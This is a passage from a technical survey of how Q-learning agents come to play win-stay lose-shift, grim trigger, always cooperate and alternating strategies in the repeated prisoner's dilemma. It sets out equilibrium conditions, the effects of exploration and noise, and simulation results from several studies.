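For other discount factors, the best reply changes. Geng and colleagues find that in the donation game it is to always cooperate if δ > c/b and to always defect otherwise. With more general payoffs there can also be a middle range, which Usui and Ueda derive. In the running example, always cooperating is best above δ = 0.429 and always defecting is best below 0.111. In between, the best reply is to defect in one round and cooperate in the next to regain the other player's cooperation. None of these replies is tit-for-tat, except in ties at exact parameter values.

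### What exploration does to WSLS and grim trigger

When agents explore at a constant rate, how quickly a pair returns to cooperation matters more than how strongly it deters defection. At ε = 0.1, the WSLS pair mostly cooperates and averages a payoff of about 0.63 per round, while the grim trigger pair mostly defects and averages about 0.15. Two players who always defect average 0.14, so grim trigger players who explore gain almost nothing from being able to cooperate.

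Exploration also changes the Q-values. For WSLS at ε = 0.1, cooperating instead of defecting lowers the current round's expected payoff by 0.29, slightly less than before, because the other player occasionally defects anyway. But cooperating after CC or DD raises the chance that the two players' moves match from 5% to 95%, and a match raises the next round's expected payoff by 0.52. The discounted benefit is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.351, so the value gap is 0.061 instead of 0.15. The formula in Meylahn and Schäfer's appendix gives the same number, and they show that the gap for WSLS is always smallest in CC and DD.

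For grim trigger, the gap after joint cooperation is still large, about 1.0. The weak point is the punishment. After joint defection, a player could cooperate in the hope that the other explores in the same round, which has a probability of 5%. If this works, cooperation restarts, and the restart is worth 1.81. The attempt costs 0.11 and brings an expected benefit of 0.05 × 0.75 × 1.81 = 0.068, so defecting is still better, but only by 0.042. A more patient learner puts a higher value on the restart, and at some point the attempt becomes worthwhile. Mutual grim trigger then stops being an equilibrium. Geng and colleagues find this upper limit in the donation game. The same calculation for the running example's payoffs gives:

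| Exploration rate | Grim trigger is an equilibrium for | WSLS is an equilibrium for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | δ > 0.333 | δ > 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.377 < δ < 0.843 | δ > 0.620 |
| 0.2 | 0.432 < δ < 0.789 | δ > 0.795 |

Exploration thus favours WSLS over grim trigger among patient learners, but not in every case. When ε rises from 0.1 to 0.2 at δ = 0.75, WSLS stops being an equilibrium and grim trigger remains one, though two grim trigger players would still spend most of their time defecting.

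WSLS also brings play back to CC by itself after a defection, which gives a learner the repeated experience it needs to value cooperation correctly. Usui and Ueda let a Q-learner with ε = 0.01 play against fixed strategies, with payoffs T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. Against WSLS, it learned the best reply, which is WSLS at δ = 0.9 and always defect at δ = 0.2. Against grim trigger at δ = 0.2, the best reply is also always defect, but the learner learned grim trigger. Its first defection ended the opponent's cooperation for good, so in each game it updated its estimate for defecting after CC only once. When the grim trigger opponent made errors in 1% of its moves, play could return to CC, and the learner learned to always defect.

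In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, which use exploration rates from 0.1 to 0.2, grim trigger is "practically absent" at all payoffs, though it was not negligible in Schaefer's. Geng and colleagues started pairs at always defect in a repeated donation game and saw them move to WSLS. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the agents favor WSLS over grim trigger, because WSLS was the only cooperative equilibrium available at the end of those runs. Exploration had fallen to 0.01, and by their formula grim trigger is then an equilibrium only for discount factors up to about 0.985, while theirs was 0.999.

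### Playing against a constant defector

An obvious objection to WSLS is that a player who always defects can exploit it every second round. In the running example, the WSLS player averages only 0.05 per round, while the defector averages 0.55. The same opponent could exploit grim trigger or tit-for-tat only once.

The defector's 0.55 is still less than the 0.7 it could earn by cooperating with WSLS, as the condition T + P < 2R guarantees. If the condition fails, exploiting WSLS every second round earns more than joint cooperation, and the objection is decisive no matter how patient the players are.

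The objection also assumes that the WSLS player never learns. Suppose a Q-learner with α = 0.1 starts with the WSLS values for play without exploration, which are 2.8 for cooperating after DD and 2.65 for defecting. Its opponent then begins to defect in every round. The first failed attempt at cooperation lowers the 2.8 to 2.685 and the second lowers it to 2.581, so the learner now prefers to defect after DD. It will still try cooperation again for a while, because its estimate for defecting is also too high for this opponent and falls as well. Eventually the estimates approach their correct values of 0.4 for defecting and 0.3 for cooperating, and the learner consistently prefers to defect. The loss to a constant defector is therefore temporary for a learner but permanent for a program with WSLS fixed in its code.

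### Whether learners reach the equilibrium

Mutual WSLS is an equilibrium, but that doesn't determine how often learners reach it. Meylahn and Janssen draw a graph with an arrow from every strategy to its best reply. For the running example without exploration, nine of the 16 arrows point to always defect. Only two point to WSLS, one from WSLS itself and one from DCCD.

When players take turns learning exact best replies, as in Usui and Ueda's model, the outcome depends only on the second player's starting strategy. Of the 16 possible starting strategies, 13 lead to mutual always defect, two to mutual WSLS, and one, grim trigger, to mutual grim trigger. If learners behaved like this, WSLS would be a rare outcome, and the pairs that Geng and colleagues started at always defect would never have left it.

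Q-learners can leave an equilibrium because they learn gradually and from noisy samples. According to Geng and colleagues, each batch of rounds contains a somewhat different mix of experiences, and these fluctuations can carry a pair from one equilibrium to another. They also prove that an equilibrium with strictly positive value gaps is locally stable, meaning that the expected updates bring the Q-values back after a small disturbance. This supports the stability of WSLS once a pair is close to it, but doesn't establish how close a pair must start to reach it.

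A pair can leave win-stay lose-shift even when it is locally stable, because the proof concerns average updates and a single update can be larger than the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting. At ε = 0.1, the equilibrium values after CC are 2.582 for cooperating and 2.521 for defecting, a gap of 0.061. If A then defects by accident, B's estimate for cooperating falls by α × 1.036. With α = 0.1 the drop is 0.104, so a single accident is enough to make B prefer defection after CC. With α = 0.01 the same accident removes only about a sixth of the gap.

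## Always cooperate

Mutual always cooperate (ALLC) is not an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for any payoffs or discount factor. Yet it is one of the three profiles that make up most of the cooperation in Schaefer's simulations, where it tends to displace win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) as conditions become more favourable to cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer also find it often enough to track it alongside the three equilibria.

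### Why it is never an equilibrium

An opponent that always cooperates will cooperate in the next round whatever the player does now. Defecting therefore doesn't lower the player's later payoffs, and only the current round's payoff matters, which is T for defecting and R for cooperating.

In Usui and Ueda's solution for mutual ALLC, cooperating is worth R / (1 − δ) in all four states, and defecting once is worth T + δR / (1 − δ). In the running example these are 2.8 and 3.1. Defecting is always worth T − R more, which is positive in every prisoner's dilemma, so correct Q-values are always higher for defection than for cooperation. A higher discount factor doesn't change this gap, because defecting causes no future loss.

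Exploration can change the size of this gain but not its sign. If the other player defects by accident with probability ε/2, defecting is worth (1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S) more than cooperating. At ε = 0.1, this is 0.29 in the running example instead of 0.3. In the donation game, T − R and P − S both equal the cost c, and Geng and colleagues find a gain of exactly c in every state at every exploration rate.

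### A small temptation in noisy estimates

A learner, however, has to estimate these values from payoffs that jump whenever either player explores. With payoffs multiplied by (1 − δ), the gain from defecting is (1 − δ)(T − R), or 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 in the running example. In a game with R = 0.975, P = 0.025 and δ = 0.9, the gain is only 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025.

Suppose both learners hold ALLC with α = ε = 0.1, and B defects by accident. A receives 0 instead of R, so its estimate for cooperating is α(1 − δ)R lower than it would be after an ordinary round. This difference is 0.0175 in the running example and 0.00975 in the other game, where it is almost four times the temptation.

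Accidents like this keep happening, and their effects overlap. Most rounds lead from joint cooperation (CC) back to CC, so the learner updates its estimate for cooperating there mainly from that same estimate, and each new payoff has a weight of only α(1 − δ). If the other states are worth about as much as CC, the standard deviation of the estimate is roughly

R √[(ε/2)(1 − ε/2)] × √[α(1 − δ)/2].

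| | R = 0.7, δ = 0.75 | R = 0.975, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting | 0.075 | 0.0025 |
| Effect of one accident on the estimate | 0.0175 | 0.00975 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.017 | 0.015 |

In the first game the temptation is more than four times the typical error, so a learner should notice it. In the second it is only a sixth of the typical error, so which action looks better at a given moment depends mostly on chance.

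More weight on the future makes the problem worse, because the temptation shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ while the noise shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − δ). If the payoffs are not multiplied by 1 − δ, the temptation stays at T − R while the variance of the estimates grows as 1 / (1 − δ). Meylahn and Schäfer cite this growth as one reason they left discount factors above 0.85 out of their simulations.

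### Why learners return to cooperation

Noise alone would favour defection about as often as cooperation. Cooperation has an advantage because a learner revises the value of an action only when it takes that action. While A prefers to cooperate after CC, it tries defection there in only 5% of rounds, so an estimate for defecting that is too low rises slowly. Too little exploration can therefore delay the discovery that defecting pays, but not for long at these settings. If the estimate starts at 2.0 in the running example and A's partner always cooperates, it takes about 13 accidental defections, or around 260 rounds, to lift it above 2.8.

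What happens after the discovery matters more. Suppose both learners store 2.8 for cooperating in every state, and A's estimate for defecting after CC has just reached 2.81. B's estimate for the same action is 2.6, and all other estimates for defecting are lower. If neither learner explores for a while, the standard update rule with α = 0.1 gives:

| Rounds | What happens | A after CC: cooperate / defect | B after CC: cooperate / defect |
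|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2.80 / 2.81 | 2.80 / 2.60 |
| 1–8 | A defects on B in every second round | 2.80 / 2.91 | 2.56 / 2.60 |
| 9–12 | Both defect in every second round | 2.80 / 2.78 | 2.56 / 2.52 |

A gains from defecting at first. But the four sucker's payoffs lower B's estimate for cooperating until B also prefers to defect after CC. Defection then earns both players P instead of T, and after two joint defections both prefer to cooperate again. Both learners are back in ALLC twelve rounds after A left it.

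A returns to cooperation because it kept an outdated estimate of 2.8 for cooperating after CC. While B was defecting there, cooperating was worth about 2.1, but A didn't cooperate there and so never corrected the estimate. Once B switched back, the estimate was roughly right again. The return isn't guaranteed. If B's estimate for defecting had been much lower, A could have exploited B for longer, and accidents during the twelve rounds could have led the pair to other strategies.

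Geng and colleagues derive the same imbalance for one-shot games, where the estimate for the preferred action adjusts faster than the other. Xu and Zhao show that if memoryless learners instead update the values of both actions every round, which removes the imbalance, only joint defection can last.

### How a pair gets there

Meylahn and Schäfer use best responses to explain how agents arrive at ALLC. ALLC can be a best response to grim trigger, tit-for-tat, DCCC, CCDC and DCDD. By their recurrence theorem, if ALLC is a best response to at least one strategy, pairs with a small enough learning rate keep returning to mutual ALLC.

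Grim trigger is the least obvious case. As the section on WSLS explained, a patient enough learner does better to cooperate after joint defection and wait for a grim trigger player to cooperate by accident. A grim trigger player intends to defect after DC and CD too, so the same action is best in all three states. ALLC therefore becomes the best reply at exactly the discount factor above which mutual grim trigger stops being an equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, this limit depends strongly on the payoffs:

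| R | P | ALLC is the best reply to grim trigger for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | δ > 0.843 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | δ > 0.598 |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | δ > 0.377 |

Waiting for an accident sacrifices little payoff if P is close to S, and the reward is large if R is close to T. So the conditions that reduce the temptation to leave ALLC also make ALLC a best reply over a wider range of discount factors.

The best-response account explains why ALLC recurs better than it explains how often. Mutual grim trigger almost never appears in the simulations, so learners can't often reach ALLC by both abandoning grim trigger. A single learner may still hold grim trigger or tit-for-tat for a time, but the published occupation times would not show this because they cover only five profiles, in each of which both learners use the same strategy. The theorem also gives no lower bound on how long ALLC lasts once a pair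 reaches it.

Agents may also learn ALLC because the prisoner's dilemma is close to games that favour cooperation more. If R rises above T, it becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's action. The gain from defecting on a constant cooperator, T − R, is then negative, so mutual ALLC is an equilibrium, at least if exploration is rare. If S also rises above P, the game becomes a harmony game, in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and mutual ALLC is always an equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer find ALLC mostly where R is close to T. Where P is also close to S, they attribute its prevalence to the nearby harmony game. They suggest that learning may blur the distinction between such games because Q-values only approximate future payoffs.

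### The forced-deviation test

As long as nobody deviates, two ALLC players, two WSLS players and two grim trigger players all produce the same endless joint cooperation. A researcher who can read the Q-tables can tell them apart by the preferred actions. One who can only run the programs can instead force a deviation:

1. Switch off learning and exploration, and start the pair at CC.
2. Make one player defect for a single round.
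3. Let both players follow their strategies again, and record the next few rounds.

The table shows the moves when the first player is forced to defect, with that player's move written first. The last column gives the change in that player's discounted total payoff in the running example.

| Both play | Forced round | Next three rounds | Gain from the defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | DC | CC, CC, CC | +0.30 |
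| WSLS | DC | DD, CC, CC | −0.15 |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD, DC, CD | −0.51 |
| Grim trigger | DC | DD, DD, DD | −1.50 |

The defector comes out ahead only against ALLC. Learning must be off during the test because a learner that holds ALLC can change its strategy after being exploited, as B did above, and the result would then reflect both the strategy's response and the effect of the update.

Forcing one player to defect once can't distinguish ALLC from DCCC, because both return to CC at once. To tell them apart, the researcher has to force both players to defect in the same round, after which two ALLC players cooperate again and two DCCC players defect forever. If the players may hold different strategies, the researcher also has to force each one to defect separately. For example, when an ALLC player faces a tit-for-tat player, a defection by the ALLC player is punished for one round,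 while a defection by the tit-for-tat player isn't punished.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn apply a related idea to pricing algorithms, but examine the paths back from every state instead of forcing one deviation. In their most collusive runs at a discount factor of 0.95, the return paths from nearly all states typically pass through a single state. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint defection has a similar role under WSLS, since play passes through it on the way from DC or CD to CC. Under ALLC, every state leads directly to CC, so there is no intermediate state.

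### Whether "cooperative strategy" is the right name

Schaefer counts mutual ALLC as cooperative, as do Meylahn and Schäfer, because both studies classify profiles by behaviour rather than incentives. An economist who defines cooperation in a repeated game as future punishment outweighing the temptation to defect now would not count ALLC but would count grim trigger, which both studies exclude.

The behavioural label is reasonable for measuring outcomes. If two firms charge a high price for a year, their customers pay it whether or not a price cut would have started a price war. Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows that even learners without memory, which cannot retaliate, cooperate at some payoffs. But the label is misleading for predicting whether cooperation would survive a change of opponent. A program with ALLC fixed in its code would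 let a constant defector earn T in every round, whereas a Q-learner that currently holds ALLC would eventually stop cooperating. Its learning therefore provides some of the deterrence that its strategy lacks.

Geng and colleagues attribute cooperation in the one-shot game to "insufficient exploration and biased value estimates", because a player would still earn more by defecting. This description partly fits ALLC in the repeated game, where defection is also better in every state and the return to cooperation in the example above depended on an outdated estimate. Optimistic starting values can't be the whole explanation. They might be another source of bias, since Schaefer starts every entry at R / (1 − δ), exactly the value of cooperating under mutual ALLC, but Meylahn and Schäfer find ALLC at settings where runs from ten different starts mostly end with similar occupation times.

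"Insufficient exploration" is a weaker explanation when R is almost equal to T. More exploration would give the learner more samples of defection, but it would also make the other player deviate by accident more often, which adds noise to the estimates. A lower learning rate would help more because it averages over more rounds. In the game with R = 0.975 and δ = 0.9, reducing the standard deviation to a third of the temptation would take a learning rate of about 0.0003, a thirtieth of the lowest rate in either study. The temptation is therefore learnable in principle, but the learners in these simulations cannot learn it reliably. They can hardly distinguish a prisoner's dilemma this close to a harmony game from an actual harmony game.

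## Alternating between joint cooperation and joint defection

Two players who both use win-stay lose-shift (WSLS), or both use always cooperate (ALLC), settle into steady joint cooperation. Many pairs in the simulations instead alternate between joint cooperation in one round and joint defection in the next. Each player earns R and P in turn, an average of (R + P)/2 per round. In the running example this is 0.4, compared with 0.7 for steady cooperation and 0.1 for joint defection. As long as neither player explores, neither exploits the other.

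### Strategies that produce the pattern

To alternate in this way, both players must cooperate after joint defection (DD) and defect after joint cooperation (CC). Any strategy whose first letter is C and last letter is D does this. The two middle letters matter only after a round in which one player cooperates and the other defects, which an accident can cause. The table shows what follows such an accident, and how a pair that kept its strategy would divide its time among the possible outcomes at ε = 0.1.

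| Both play | After one unequal round | Joint cooperation | Joint defection | One player defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDDD | Joint defection, then the alternation resumes | 43% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| CCCD | Joint cooperation, then the alternation resumes | 47.5% | 43% | 9.5% |
| CCDD | The players take turns exploiting each other | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| CDCD | The same player keeps exploiting the other | 25% | 25% | 50% |

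Without exploration, all four pairs behave identically if they start from CC or DD. With exploration, only CDDD and CCCD pairs alternate most of the time. A CCDD or CDCD pair spends half its time in unequal rounds, where one agent cooperates and the other defects, because it needs another exploratory move to leave them. CDCD also does not meet Schaefer's definition of a cooperative profile.

### One pattern, several names

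Four studies of Q-learners describe this behaviour, each in its own words:

| Study | Name | Definition | Strategies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaefer | Oscillate | Both players alternate between joint defection and joint cooperation | CDDD, CCCD, CCDD |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | Anti-grim trigger | Cooperate after joint defection, otherwise defect | CDDD |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Lose-shift | Cooperate after joint defection, otherwise defect | CDDD |
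| Kasberger and colleagues | None | Cooperate only if both players defected in the last rounds | CDDD, for one round of memory |

Schaefer defines the profile by the path of play, so his category may be wider than the others. The name Meylahn and Schäfer use refers to the state in which the player cooperates. Grim trigger cooperates only after CC, and CDDD only after DD. The name "lose-shift" fits because a CDDD player changes its move after the two low payoffs, P and S. But it also changes its move after R, which is its only difference from WSLS.

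In the 2024 version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues call the strategy "hitherto undocumented", but Schaefer had reported the behaviour in 2023, although he didn't state the rule explicitly. Kasberger and colleagues' description is also ambiguous for learners with longer memory. A learner that waits for two joint defections in a row would cooperate in one round in three, and a pair of them would average 0.3 in the running example.

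### Why mutual CDDD is not an equilibrium

Suppose both players hold CDDD and have just defected together. The other player is about to cooperate. The first player can follow its strategy or defect once:

| Choice after DD | Payoff now | Payoff next round | State after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | P | DD |
| Defect | T | P | DD |

The next state is CC if the player cooperates and DC if it defects. Under CDDD, both players defect after either state, so the next payoff is P in both cases and play returns to DD. Defecting therefore gains T − R and does not reduce later payoffs. Since T − R is positive in every prisoner's dilemma, mutual CDDD is not an equilibrium at any discount factor.

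In the running example, cooperating after DD is worth 1.77 and defecting is worth 2.07, a gain of 0.30 that is still 0.30 at ε = 0.1. Defecting after CC, DC or CD, as the strategy prescribes, is correct because the other player is about to defect. Defecting too earns P instead of S and leads to DD, where the other player cooperates again. The best reply to CDDD is therefore to always defect, which earns T and P alternately, an average of 0.55 per round.

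The gain from defecting after DD is T − R, the same margin as for ALLC, so noise in the Q-values can hide it here too. This helps explain why Meylahn and Schäfer find both profiles mainly where R is close to T. In the nearby stag hunt, this gain is negative, so mutual CDDD is an equilibrium even though both players would earn more from steady cooperation. Neither player can establish steady cooperation alone, because the other defects after CC.

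Unlike ALLC, CDDD rarely appears when P is close to S. Meylahn and Schäfer attribute this to the nearby snowdrift game, in which S exceeds P and mutual CDDD is not an equilibrium. This explanation is incomplete because mutual CDDD is not an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma either. It fails in both games because T exceeds R, so being close to the snowdrift game doesn't put it at a new disadvantage.

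Best replies offer another explanation. A DCCC player defects only after DD, so a learner can exploit it in every round as long as play stays out of DD. After DD, the learner does well to cooperate once and then go back to exploiting the other player. The strategy that does this is CDDD. In the running example without exploration, CDDD is the best reply to DCCC for any δ above 0.1.

With exploration, exploiting a DCCC player is risky because that player may defect by accident, which leads to DD, and the learner then loses payoff in the restart. If R is very close to T, avoiding this risk can be worth more than the extra payoff from exploitation. For R = 0.975, δ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the best reply to DCCC is CDDD if P is above about 0.18, and ALLC if P is lower. This matches the direction of the simulation results, though learners may also reach either strategy in other ways.

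### From always defect to win-stay lose-shift

The alternating profile can also be a stage on the way to steady cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues prove this for self-play, with one shared Q-table. The players start in DD with a table that prefers defection in every state, and they never explore. They reach WSLS if the starting values meet these conditions:

- P / (1 − δ) < Q(DD, C)
- Q(DD, C) < (P + δR) / (1 − δ²) < Q(CC, C), and Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C)
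- Q(CC, C) < R / (1 − δ)

In the running example, the estimate for cooperating after DD must lie between 0.4 and 1.43, and the estimate for cooperating after CC between 1.43 and 2.8. The following starting table meets the conditions. With α = 0.1, the values develop like this:

| Rounds played | After DD: cooperate / defect | After CC: cooperate / defect | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 / 1.500 | 2.000 / 2.200 | DDDD |
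| 24 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 2.000 / 2.200 | CDDD |
| 28 | 1.247 / 0.999 | 2.000 / 1.971 | CDDC (WSLS) |

1. **Always defect to CDDD.** The players earn 0.1 in every round, so the estimate for defecting after DD falls towards 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4. The estimate for cooperating there stays at 1.0 because nobody cooperates. After 24 rounds cooperation has the higher estimate.
2. **CDDD to WSLS.** The players now reach CC in every second round and defect there. This defection earns only P, since the other player defects too, so its estimate falls. After two such defections it is below the estimate for cooperating.
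3. **Staying in WSLS.** The players cooperate after DD and again after CC. Cooperation earns 0.7 in every round, so its estimate after CC rises towards 2.8 and the preference doesn't change again.

The alternating stage is necessary because players who always defect never visit CC. They can't discover that defecting there is unprofitable until they start cooperating after DD.

Each condition prevents a particular failure. If the estimate for cooperating after DD started below 0.4, the estimate for defecting would never fall below it, and the players would defect forever. If the estimate for cooperating after CC started at 1.2, the players would alternate forever, because the estimate for defecting after CC settles at 1.43. The alternating profile isn't an equilibrium, but without exploration neither player would ever try defecting after DD. If the estimate for cooperating after CC started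 above 2.8, it would fall while the players cooperated, and the estimate for defecting could overtake it.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When a programmer can't set the values directly, Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the learner on completely random play. This gives every state the same values, with a higher value for defecting than for cooperating, so Q(DD, D) is larger than Q(CC, C) and the second condition fails. In the running example, random play gives 2.0 for cooperating and 2.2 for defecting in every state. The players still reach WSLS from these values, after five rounds of joint defection and ten of alternation. Schaefer's starting value of R / (1 − δ) for every entry doesn't meet the conditions either, so the theorem doesn't explain the cooperation in his simulations.

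### What exploration changes in the proof

Bertrand and colleagues prove a weaker result for players that explore. If α and ε are small enough, the players reach "Pavlov or lose-shift" (WSLS or CDDD) with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. This result holds even if the players only reach the alternating profile, where the payoff is 0.4 instead of 0.7 in the running example. Bertrand and colleagues count this as success because they call every strategy other than always defect collusive. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the players stay in either profile.

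In the proof, one update changes an entry by at most α(T − S) / (1 − δ), so a few accidents leave the table close to the path it would follow without exploration. With a smaller α, the argument holds despite more accidents. If accidents push the players from CDDD back to always defect, they can try again, and the estimate for defecting after CC may already be lower than before.

The bound on the number of accidents is very loose. With ε as defined here, the probability that at most k of n rounds have an accident is at least 1 − 2ⁿεᵏ⁺¹. For the example's 24 rounds to have no accidents, this bound is informative only if ε is below about one in 17 million, yet the actual probability at ε = 0.02 is 62%. The theorem therefore establishes that the path exists when ε is small enough, but the simulations are a better guide to when learners take it.

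### The experiments

The main experiments use T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8, with δ = 0.6. Rescaled to T = 1 and S = 0, the other payoffs become R = 0.9 and P = 0.1. Without exploration, mutual WSLS is an equilibrium for any δ above 0.125, so the game is very favourable to cooperation. Variants with rescaled R between 0.875 and 0.95 give similar results, and the players reach cooperation sooner when R is higher.

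For each combination of learning rate α and exploration rate ε, Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 games of 2,000 rounds from optimistic starting values. Smaller values of both made cooperation more likely, as the theorem suggests. At ε = 0.4 (0.2 in their definition), no run reached cooperation. They attribute this to WSLS no longer being an equilibrium, but according to the value-gap formula in their appendix, WSLS remains an equilibrium in this game up to an ε of about 0.51. Noise is a more likely reason, because at ε = 0.4 and α = 0.1, a single accidental defection by the other player lowers the estimated value of cooperating after CC by more than the gap between the two actions' values.

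They also trained a small neural network in place of the table, with δ = 0.8. It played first against a random opponent and then against itself, with exploration gradually falling. The five runs they show also reached WSLS, but by a different route. The network learned to cooperate first after CD, then after DD and then after CC, and it returned to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000. These runs are better evidence that self-play can end in WSLS than that it must first pass through the alternating profile.

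### One shared table or two

Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis. Without exploration, the theorem also applies to two learners with separate tables if the tables start out identical and the learners start in DD. They then receive the same payoffs and make the same updates, so they behave as if they shared a table. But any difference between the tables, or a single accidental move, can break this symmetry.

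Suppose learner A begins to cooperate after DD while learner B still defects. If neither changes its strategy, A alternates between earning S and P, and its estimated value of cooperating after DD falls towards 0.17. B alternates between earning T and P, and its estimated value of defecting after DD rises towards 2.46. A's move towards the alternating profile therefore reinforces B's defection after DD.

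Independent learners may still get through this stage if their preferences change at nearly the same time, or if A keeps trying until B changes too. Bertrand and colleagues cite Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, in which independent learners move between several strategies but play WSLS most of the time on average. A proof for that case would need the long-run distribution over Q-tables, which Bertrand and colleagues leave to future work.

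### Taking turns at exploitation

Two players can also alternate out of step and exploit each other in turn, as in the tit-for-tat echo. Each then earns (T + S)/2 on average, which is 0.5 in the running example and more than the 0.4 from alternating in step. In both patterns each player cooperates in half the rounds, so the patterns can't be distinguished by cooperation rate.

Taking turns defecting yields a higher average payoff than alternating in step if T + S is larger than R + P. In the games of Kasberger and colleagues, T = 50, S = 12 and P = 25, so taking turns yields an average of 31 per round. Alternating in step yields 28.5 for R = 32, 32.5 for R = 40 and 36.5 for R = 48. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, the two patterns yield the same average payoff.

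Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, conjecture that players tend to develop turn-taking if T + S > 2R, and joint cooperation otherwise. Their main evidence comes from a laboratory game in which people chose between two roads and earned the most by taking turns on the faster one. Of 24 pairs, 17 learned to take turns persistently, often only after many rounds.

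They also simulated two prisoner's dilemmas, both with R = 0, P = −200 and S = −300. The players learned steady joint cooperation with T = 100 and learned to take turns with T = 500. Unlike Q-learners, these players replaced a response to the last round if its average payoff had fallen below their recent average. They also sometimes changed responses at random. The paper shows one representative run of each game, so the simulations illustrate the conjecture but don't test it thoroughly.

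In the running example and in all of Meylahn and Schäfer's games, 2R is larger than T + S, so the conjecture predicts no turn-taking. Their learners still spend a noticeable share of time in CD and DC, divided equally between the two. This equal division doesn't establish that they take turns, because accidents produce CD and DC rounds in every profile, and long periods in which one player exploits the other would also balance out over 200 million rounds if each player were the exploiter equally often.

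Learners without memory can't represent either pattern as a strategy, so any switching between cooperation and defection comes from changes in their Q-value estimates and need not be regular.

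## How the shares change with payoffs and the discount factor

Three simulation studies varied the payoffs and the discount factor systematically. In all three, always defect (ALLD) loses ground as joint cooperation pays more and as the learners give more weight to the future. The studies differ on which profile takes its place, and on whether learners ever hold grim trigger. Their designs also differ in several ways:

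| | Schaefer | Kasberger and colleagues | Meylahn and Schäfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter combinations | 150,000 | 900, with 12 in the main comparison | 13,680 |
| Games per combination | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Length of a game | 1 million rounds | Until preferences stop changing | 200 million rounds |
| Discount factor δ | 0.525 to 0.975 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 |
| Learning rate α | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.15 in the main comparison | 0.1 to 0.2 |
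| Exploration rate ε | 0.01 to 0.1, constant | Fades from 1 towards 0 | 0.1 to 0.2, constant |
| What the shares count | Pairs, by their final Q-tables | Single learners, by their final Q-tables | Rounds that a pair spends in a profile |

### From defection to win-stay lose-shift to always cooperate

Schaefer arranges his games by two quantities. The first is proportional to δ + r − 1, where r is the reward for joint cooperation when T = 1 and P = 0. Without exploration, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is above 1 − r, so δ + r − 1 is the distance between δ and that threshold. This distance is 0.417 in the running example and always below 1. The second quantity is an index of how favourable the game is to cooperation. For given δ and r, the index rises as s, the loss from cooperating alone, gets smaller. For each pair of δ and r, Schaefer chose fifteen values of s that spread the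 index evenly from −5 to 10.

At low values of the index, most pairs of agents end in mutual always defect (ALLD). As the index rises, win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) is the first cooperative profile to appear, at almost every distance from the grim trigger threshold. If δ + r − 1 is above one half, the change from defection to cooperation is abrupt, and a further rise in the index brings more always cooperate (ALLC) and less WSLS. Every combination of δ and r contributes the same number of games at each level of the index, so the shift from WSLS to ALLC must come mainly from a smaller s. When s is small, the payoff from cooperating alone is only slightly below the payoff from joint defection.

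Cooperation increases more gradually closer to the threshold, where exploitative profiles are particularly common. Schaefer also finds some games near the threshold with cooperation rates close to one at low learning rates, which none of his three main cooperative profiles explains.

Schaefer maps the share of the alternating profile, the third of those main profiles, but does not comment on where it is high, so the other two studies are more informative about it. He also repeated selected combinations with five million rounds per game and got similar results.

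### Twelve games with fading exploration

Kasberger and colleagues fix T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 and set R to 32, 40 or 48. Rescaled so that T = 1 and S = 0, P is 0.34 and R is 0.53, 0.74 or 0.95. They combine each value of R with four discount factors, which gives twelve treatments.

Exploration in the main runs is brief. It is set so that pure chance is expected to lead a learner to each entry of its Q-table 20 times. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) give the formula that links this number to how fast exploration declines in *Online Appendix for Algorithmic Cooperation*. By that formula, a learner with one round of memory makes about 1,900 random picks in total, only about ten of them after round 10,000.

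With R = 32 or 40 and δ = 0.5 or 0.75, at least 98.8% of these learners always defect. The other eight treatments give the following percentages of learners:

| R | δ | ALLD | WSLS | ALLC | CDDD | Tit-for-tat | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.9 | 67.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 24.2 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 17.1 | 27.8 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 43.1 | 18.4 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 18.4 |
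| 40 | 0.95 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| 48 | 0.5 | 90.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 47.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 37.8 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| 48 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 56.2 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 64.2 | 6.0 | 9.7 |

These numbers are the same in the 2023 appendix and the 2026 version of the paper. They describe individual learners, so a CDDD share of 64.2% does not mean that both learners hold CDDD in 64.2% of pairs. The ALLD column also includes DDDC learners whose play ended outside joint cooperation (CC), and the ALLC column includes DCCC learners whose play ended outside joint defection (DD).

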